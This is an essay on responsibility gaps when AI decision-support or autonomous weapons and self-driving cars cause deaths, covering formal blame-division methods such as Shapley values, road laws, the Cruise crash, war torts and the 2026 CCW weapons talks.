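Some cases look like responsibility gaps even though people are to blame. This can happen when many people contribute to a harm, which scholars called the problem of many hands and described in governments and companies long before learning machines became common. Suppose an engineer leaves out pictures of drilling rigs, a manager shortens a warning, a staff officer allows forty seconds per image, and an analyst keeps quiet about a doubt. Each is slightly at fault, but no one's fault seems serious enough to justify blaming them for two deaths. There is plenty of blame, but it is hard to divide among them.

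When many people contribute to a death, there can be a true gap in responsibility if each acted reasonably and the danger arose only from the combination of their actions. Even then, an investigator should ask whether anyone had the job of looking at the whole system. If an army gave nobody that job, the gap comes from the army's own choices, as *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* holds. That view goes too far as a general rule, because an institution can choose carefully and still meet a combination of faults that no reasonable test would have revealed.

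In other cases someone is clearly at fault but nobody can prove who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the Minab case, the public does not know who was supposed to correct the database entry or which commanders ignored the reported alerts. Those people would be just as responsible if their names never came out. Better logs and less secrecy would help the families more than a new theory of responsibility would.

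An investigator with every record, unlimited time and honest witnesses could tell these cases apart. If the investigator finds one guilty person, only proof was missing. If the investigator finds a dozen small faults, the case is a problem of many hands. A true responsibility gap exists only if everyone acted reasonably and a human who made the system's error would have deserved blame.

### Which weapons leave a true gap?

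When AI is used for decision support, there is usually someone to blame for a wrongful death. Bo points out that armies mostly combine people with machines instead of sending out weapons on their own, so few current cases involve a weapon acting alone. When a person approves every strike, investigators can examine what that person believed about the target. If the working conditions excuse that person, investigators can turn to whoever set them.

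Sparrow agrees that human approval avoids his dilemma for now, but doubts that this will last. Fighting may become too fast for people, and an enemy can jam the link to the human approver. He also saw that a milder form of the problem arises even when people make the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to act on icons that an AI system has marked "friend" or "foe", with no time to check the data behind them. Matthias makes a similar point about medicine, where having an expert verify every diagnosis is no solution if people use the machine because no expert is available.

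Jovana Davidovic, whose *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI* (2025) also concerns this problem, argues that AI agents can leave human judgement without effect. If that is right, some decision-support systems are morally close to autonomous weapons, even though someone still presses a button. But the people who designed the process and chose to rely on it would remain responsible for that choice.

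When a weapon selects its own targets, nobody looks at the truck or forms a mistaken belief about it. The last human decision may be the commander's choice of weapon, area and hours. A commander who sends the weapon where drilling rigs are common, without asking whether anyone tested it on them, deserves blame. The argument for a responsibility gap comes closest to succeeding when the tests were thorough and the risk was fair to everyone exposed, including drillers, because there may then be nobody to blame for a wrong strike.

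Even then, the weapon would not necessarily be wrong to use. If it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would, banning it would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that someone could be blamed for them. Sparrow could reply that respect for the dead does not depend on how many people die. But much of the respect he describes consists of telling relatives who made the decision and why, and a commander who took a justified risk can do that without being guilty of anything. Sparrow's objection does hold against weapons whose errors nobody can estimate, because a commander who used one could not give relatives a good reason.

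## How can blame be divided into shares?

Suppose the inquiry into the drillers' deaths finds three parties at fault. The vendor hid the software's real error rate, the operator skipped a required check, and the commander cut the time for each review. This is a small case of the problem of many hands. An investigator may want to say how much blame belongs to each party, and computer scientists have proposed several formulas for dividing it, based on theories of causation and the mathematics of cooperation.

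### When failings overlap

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given act. It works well if all three failings were necessary for the strike, because correcting any one of them would have saved the drillers.

But suppose a review could catch the false label only if the operator ran the check and had enough time to study the result. The operator skipped the check, and the commander allowed too little time. The strike then required the vendor's failing and at least one of these two. Correcting either one alone would not have prevented the strike, so the test clears both the operator and the commander.

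The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 article, deal with such cases by asking how close an act came to being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the act becomes decisive. An act that is not a cause at all scores 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one winning vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

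If the drillers' deaths needed all three failings, k is 0 for each party and each has a degree of 1. If the deaths needed the vendor's failing and only one of the other two, the vendor's degree is still 1, since reporting the error rate honestly would have prevented the strike. The operator's failing becomes decisive only if the commander's is removed, so the operator's k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the commander 1/2.

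*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments with a triangle-counting game in which this measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple "would it have happened anyway?" model did. But the degrees are not shares, because they add up to 3 in the first version of the drillers' case and 2 in the second, not to 1. The measure also depends only on the smallest number of changes needed to make a factor decisive. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) points out that a method of this kind ranks a factor that matters in one combination of three changes above one that matters in hundreds of combinations of four.

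### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing the gains from cooperation in 1953, and it can divide blame too. As *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains, each party's share is its average contribution over all possible orders of joining. In the drillers' case, we add the three failings one at a time in every order, and note which one completes the conditions for the strike. With overlapping failings, the result is:

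| Order of joining | Failing that completes the conditions |
|---|---|
| Vendor, operator, commander | Operator |
| Vendor, commander, operator | Commander |
| Operator, vendor, commander | Vendor |
| Operator, commander, vendor | Vendor |
| Commander, vendor, operator | Vendor |
| Commander, operator, vendor | Vendor |

The vendor's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and the operator and commander get 1/6 each. These orders don't represent the sequence in which the parties acted. If the strike needed all three failings, the last party in each order would complete the conditions. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each share would be 1/3.

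### What each party believed

Neither calculation depends on what the parties knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame. This is a person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. After the prisoner dies, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

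Suppose the commander has heard nothing from the vendor and thinks there is a 10% chance that the software mislabels drilling rigs. The commander also thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator will skip the check. If the software has the flaw, cutting the review time has a degree of 1 when the operator runs the check and 1/2 when the operator skips it. The commander's degree of blame is:

0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2) = 0.09

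Now suppose the vendor warns the commander, who raises the 10% to 90% but cuts the time anyway. The commander's degree of blame becomes 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the vendor had kept quiet while expecting a 60% chance that a bad review would let a false label through, its degree of blame for the silence would have been 0.6. Because it gave the warning, it is not to blame for silence, though it may still be to blame for selling flawed software.

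A commander could try to keep their degree of blame low by never opening the test report. Chockler and Halpern answer that a court can use the beliefs a person should have had. They imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if judged by the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so lawyers would still have to argue about which one to use.

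### People who could have acted together

Suppose an army sends every rejected image to another analyst until somebody confirms the label. Each analyst can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) discusses the same problem among 100 fishermen who share a lake. The fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish, and each fisherman expects at least ten others to do so. Each fisherman has almost no blame when judged individually, although the group has wiped out the fish.

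Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blame of the group:

group blame = d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much the group could have lowered the chance of the harm by coordinating, c is the extra cost of doing so, and N sets how much weight that cost gets. If the analysts could have cut the chance of a wrong strike from 50% to 10% at a cost of 20, and N is 100, the group's blame is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. If they could not contact one another, the cost would be far higher and the blame close to zero. The commander could have ended the practice with one order, so any group that includes the commander could have prevented the harm at little cost.

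They then split the group's blame with the Shapley value. It is the only method that distributes all of the blame, doesn't depend on people's names, and never lowers a person's share when their contribution to every group's blame rises. In their example of a committee that fails to pass a useful bill, a member who could have switched sides at a cost of 500 has a degree of blame of 0.120, while a member whose cost was 2,000 has 0.073. By the same logic, an analyst whose commander punishes refusals deserves less blame for confirming a doubtful label.

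### Can better conduct earn more blame?

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a serious weakness in the Shapley value: it can assign someone more blame for behaving better. In one simulation, a second agent could override a first agent's mistakes for a small penalty. The second agent performed best when it had an accurate picture of the first, but the Shapley value assigned it the least blame when its picture was inaccurate. This is probably because the Shapley value also compares the second agent's conduct with what would have been best if the first agent had made no mistakes, in which case overriding would be wasteful. An analyst could similarly receive more blame for spending extra time checking poor software.

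No formula avoids this without giving up something else. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can always distribute all the blame, treat equal contributors equally, spare people who contributed nothing, and never blame anyone more for doing better. Their own method, average participation, leaves some blame unassigned and meets only a weaker version of the last condition. They also examine the Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every combination of parties equal weight. With overlapping failings, the drillers' case comes out as follows:

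| Method | Vendor | Operator | Commander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would it have happened anyway?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average participation | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

All five methods put the vendor first, but its score ranges from 0.33 to 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose "Blackstone consistency", the rule that nobody should get more blame just because investigators are unsure what happened. It is named after the jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to punishing one innocent person. Suppose the unit kept no log of whether the operator ran the check. If the operator skipped it, the Shapley shares are 2/3 for the vendor and 1/6 each for the operator and the commander. If the operator ran it, the vendor and the commander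 have 1/2 each. Giving each party the lower of its two possible shares leaves the vendor with 1/2, the operator with 0 and the commander with 1/6. One third of the blame is then assigned to nobody, which is a strong reason to require logs.

Some harm would also have happened however well everyone behaved. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second 60%, so the risk of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. Mu and Najib divide only the other 88%. Averaging over the two possible orders, they get:

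first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets more of the blame because it had the better chance of stopping. By the same reasoning, more blame would go to whichever of the drillers' three parties could most reliably have prevented the strike.

### Teams of people and software

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value tends to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They consider systems in which software decides the easy cases and refers the doubtful ones to a person. They hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible if a person working alone would have avoided the error. If a person working alone would have made the same error, they hold the human reviewer responsible when the software referred the case,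 and the AI and the designer responsible when it did not.

The first rule is sensible for an analyst who would have recognised the drill without the label "launcher, 91%" on the screen. The rule for referred cases is unfair because it holds reviewers responsible for errors they could not have avoided. In all other cases, part of the responsibility goes to software, which cannot pay damages or apologise.

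If the software cannot be held at fault, someone else has to take its share of the blame, and it may not be the company that supplied it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civilian cases such as a leaked manuscript. About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault. When the researchers told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault, some of its share moved to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed it. Much of this came from scaling up the other shares in proportion, but in 26 of 95 verdicts the user or victim gained more than a proportional increase would have given them. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

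*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, in which people held a human more responsible for a mistake when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another person. A drillers' jury that could not blame the software might therefore blame the analyst too much, even if every juror first thought the software was mostly at fault.

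### Damages, blame and the choice of model

Damages have to add up to the families' loss, so the Shapley value is better for dividing them than the degree of responsibility. On a loss of $10 million, the vendor would owe about $6.7 million and the operator and commander about $1.7 million each. The Miami jury in the Tesla case reached its 67/33 split without such a formula, but a judge could use one to check whether a verdict was plausible. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley shares fit some past court decisions on accidents in which one party's act affected the damage done by the next.

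Shares of moral blame need not add up to a fixed total. If two people each do something that would be enough to kill a man, the second does not make the first half as guilty. The degree of responsibility is also inaccurate here, because the operator's score falls from 1 to 1/2 when the commander is careless too. Ordinary judgements don't seem to follow a fixed total either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, people rated the blame of an AI and a human separately, and the averages were 64.6 and 62.1 out of 100.

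The result also depends on who draws the causal model. If the army counts as one party instead of two, the strike required both the vendor's failing and the army's, so each gets a 1/2 share. The vendor's bill falls from $6.7 million to $5 million, although nobody's conduct has changed. The vendor's lawyers would prefer that model, and they might add that the operator skipped the check only because the commander had cut the time. If so, more time would have saved the drillers, which raises the commander's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1.

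In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that there may be no single right model and considers this an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model describes events better. That is a fair defence of the method, but an investigator who reports a 17% share of blame without showing the model hides the part of the work most open to dispute.

None of these numbers measures duty or malice, and neither does Douer and Meyer's measure of human influence. A vendor's manager who hides the error rate to save a contract gets the same score as one who hopes that civilians will die. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each party's intent shaped the harmful output. This would distinguish between the two managers but be less useful for an unintended failing, such as a skipped check.

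The model has to account for duty before anyone calculates degrees of responsibility. The driver's choice of road was also necessary for the strike, so by causation alone his degree of responsibility is 1, the same as the vendor's. The tables omit him only because he had no duty to avoid that road.

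## Does it help to name the responsible party in advance?

A legislature, an army or the parties to a contract can decide in advance who will answer for a machine's errors. A formula for dividing blame is used only after somebody has died, when each party wants the causal model that suits it. Most rules set in advance carry a penalty or payment, whereas nobody can enforce the promise of a general who accepts blame as a moral act.

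A rule that names the responsible party in advance could help in the drillers' case by getting money to the families, or by giving whoever can prevent the next error a reason to prevent it. Some rules also condemn a person or company for a real failing. The danger is that the rule names someone who is convenient to blame but had little control over the error.

### Road laws

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to be named as the responsible party before a car may drive itself on public roads. The car's maker or software developer must obtain authorisation for it and become the "authorised self-driving entity". The car has to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. While it drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, though they must take over if it signals them to in good time. The government can fine the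 company, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. Victims therefore do not have to wait for a dispute about the software to be settled.

The driver's immunity covers only authorised cars that don't need supervision. It would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Uber's test car or George McGee on Autopilot, because both had to supervise the system. The drillers' analyst also had to supervise a system. A military version of this Act would therefore protect a soldier who switches on an authorised autonomous weapon, but not an analyst who has forty seconds per image.

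Most of the British scheme is not yet in force. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. It scheduled pilots of driverless taxis and buses, under separate permits, for as early as spring 2026.

Germany's law on driverless vehicles, in force since July 2021, also names a person, the technical supervisor, for each vehicle. The supervisor works remotely and can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. The keeper, usually the company that runs the fleet, must pay for deaths and injuries even if no fault is proved, up to €10 million per accident. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

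Victims therefore have little reason to sue the supervisor, but a prosecutor could still charge the supervisor with negligent homicide. The law reduces that risk by requiring the vehicle to stop safely on its own when it reaches its limits or loses the radio link. The drillers' software had no equivalent, because the analyst could not rely on inaction as a safe default during those forty seconds.

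California has a more modest rule. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and let it go, saying their citation books had no box for a robot. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice carries no fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permits. An injured person still has to sue or settle.

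### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, built and ran its driverless taxis in San Francisco, so it had no separate maker or operator to blame. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped.

The software then classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after some crashes of that kind, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that studied the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software was not tracking them. They thought an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without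 checking.

Cruise met regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's staff tried to show the regulators a video of the whole crash over an unreliable internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. The company's first written report to NHTSA left it out too. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them.

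The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement in which it admitted filing a false report. Its chief executive resigned and it dismissed nine other executives, but prosecutors charged no individual. The woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

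With Cruise clearly the one responsible party, the victim got a large settlement within months and no safety driver took the blame. The fines came to about $2.1 million, far less than the settlement, and the suspension probably hurt Cruise more than either. But a company that is solely responsible also holds all the evidence and has a reason to present it favourably. A military vendor named as solely responsible would have the same incentive, so the British offence of hiding safety information matters as much as the rule about who pays.

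### States that pay without proof of fault

The drillers' families have no insurer to claim from. The state must compensate them if the strike breached international law, but a mistake made despite taking care may not be a breach. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm done by their autonomous weapons even if no person was at fault. She called such harms "war torts", and in 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in war more widely, including harm from lawful attacks. Under her proposal, the families would need to prove that the strike killed the two men, but not that anyone had been careless.

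No state has accepted such a duty. Some make voluntary payments instead, without admitting liability. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed in the Kunduz hospital, while its settlement over Iran Air Flight 655 averaged about $249,000 for each Iranian victim. Iran had taken that case to an international court, which the hospital's patients could not do. Since 2020, Congress has let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians, but the Pentagon paid nothing from that fund in the first year.

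Small payments also give an army little financial reason to improve its software. In the earlier example, $4 million spent on better training images would save ten lives over two years. At $6,000 per death, the army would save $60,000 in payments, and at $249,000 it would save about $2.5 million. The fix pays for itself only if each death costs the army at least $400,000. A war torts treaty would have to take this into account when setting payments, or governments could come to treat them as a cheap licence to keep causing these deaths.

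Crootof's scheme provides payment without condemning anyone, which should make it easier for a government to accept. It may not satisfy the victims' families. After the Kunduz tanker strike, relatives went to court even though Germany had made payments. A payment scheme should therefore allow an inquiry as well, and a government should not be able to make families give up the inquiry to receive the money.

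### A named officer

Armies can also name someone within their own ranks. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For weapons that choose their own targets, with some exceptions, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior civilian officials must give approval before development and again before use. Investigators would at least know which officials had to approve the weapon. But weapons that fire only at targets a person has selected are exempt from that review, so nobody at that level would have had to approve the drillers' software.

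Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, cites a Washington Post report that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update to the directive within 90 days. No new version was public by late September.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 policy, covers military AI generally, including software that only advises. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether their AI projects follow the policy. Such an officer could have asked, long before the strike, whether anyone had tested the drillers' software from overhead.

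Naming a responsible officer in advance helps only if that officer can hold up a purchase until their questions are answered. An officer who can only write a memo would be an easy scapegoat. Officers also change posts. If the software stays in service for ten years and each officer holds the job for two, five people will have held it, and an inquiry may blame whoever is in the job when the missile hits. The ministry would therefore need to record which officer accepted which test result.

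The two documents are useful mainly because they create duties, which military prosecutors can enforce. Neither gives families a right to money or makes anyone guilty of a crime.

### What did the 2026 weapons talks decide?

Diplomats have tried to agree on similar duties for all states under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, holds in its part on accountability that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, including by keeping the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and must have ways to investigate incidents and act on them.

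The draft is weaker on help for the people in that chain. It says only that states "should" provide understandable displays, instructions and training, although these measures would most reduce the risk of scapegoating an operator. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the measures but added that accountability means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon.

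The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Their chairman, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the report still contained measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites the Washington Post's finding that the United States and Russia forced one of the deletions, which removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Without that requirement, a chain of command can be accountable for a strike even if nobody in it had to look at the target.

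The report's definition may also leave out most of today's targeting software. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The analyst and the officer both intervened before the drillers died. But Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, points out that the definition depends on what a combination of components can do, so it could include sensors and software that might feed an autonomous weapon. On that reading, the program that labelled the truck might be covered if the army could connect it to a weapon that needs no approval.

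States had hoped to go further at the CCW's review conference in Geneva. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The states gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist reports no separate decision on accountability.

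Every state at the conference had a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

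Russia is right that existing law already applies to these weapons, since the duty to verify a target does not depend on the technology. But existing law does not specify which post must know the false alarm rate. The experts could usefully name that post even in a non-binding text, because armies could copy the rule into their own orders, where breaking it has consequences.

### Warranties, indemnities and limits on use

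An army and a vendor can divide responsibility between themselves by contract, without a treaty. In a warranty, the vendor promises that the software will perform to a stated level. In an indemnity, one side promises to cover the other's losses. Limits on use set out what the customer may not do with the product.

A performance charge could make the vendor improve the software before anyone dies. The $4 million fix would remove about 25,500 false alarms over two years, so it would just pay for itself if the vendor owed the army $157 for each one. The army would also need to charge for missed launchers, or the vendor could save money by raising the threshold. Somebody would have to count both the false alarms that analysts caught and those they accepted.

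An indemnity can have the opposite effect. A 1958 US law allows the government to cover some contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. That could ensure that victims who win in court are paid, but a vendor that knows the government will pay has less reason to spend $4 million on pictures of drilling rigs.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security.

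The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in either way, and that laws and its own policies already governed both. In its view, a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, or be able to withhold a tool in a crisis. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It said it did not object to particular operations, and that as far as it knew the two bans had not delayed any mission.

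Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the company's challenge.

Both sides have a good point. The state is responsible for how its forces fight, and voters can remove a government but not a vendor. But the vendor may know best where its product fails, and if it believes the product is unfit for some use, it ought to say so before selling it. Neither position would have protected the drillers, since humans approved that strike.

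The contract would have been more useful if it had stated the conditions in which the software was tested. If the vendor had vouched for the software only at oblique angles, a commander who sent the drone directly over the road would have knowingly exceeded that limit. The commander has to see the limit, and it has to be accurate. Otherwise the vendor could set limits so narrow that every real mission broke them, and the army would be blamed for everything.

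### Paying first and recovering later

| Version | Does the victim get money? | Reason to prevent the error | Is anyone condemned? | Who could be a scapegoat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British road law | Yes, from the insurer | Strong for the company | Company, if it broke the rules | A manager who signed for safety data |
| German road law | Yes, up to a cap | Strong for the fleet's keeper | Only after proof of fault | The technical supervisor |
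| California notices | Not through the notice | Risk to permits | The company, mildly | Hardly anyone |
| War torts | Yes, if states agreed | Depends on the sum | No | Nobody |
| Voluntary payments | Sometimes, usually little | Weak | No | Nobody |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Some, before approval | Only through discipline | Operators below the approving officials |
| JSP 936 | No | Some, if the officer can refuse | Only through discipline | The named officer |
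| CCW draft of 2025 | No | Weak while not binding | Left to each state | People in the chain of command |
| Contract terms | Only indirectly | Strong if charges are high | No | Whichever side bargained badly |

Armies could combine the best parts of these approaches. Like British insurers, the attacking state could pay the drillers' families first, without proof of fault, and then claim the money back from the vendor if the vendor had hidden its test results. The families would not need secret evidence to be paid. The army holds the logs, so it could bring the claim against the vendor that the families cannot.

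Secrecy could still prevent a court from enforcing such a contract. In 2011 the US Supreme Court heard a contract dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft the Navy had cancelled. The makers' defence depended on state secrets, so the justices refused to enforce either side's claims and left the money where it was. A contract for targeting software could avoid that result by naming, before the first strike, an arbitrator cleared to read the test reports.
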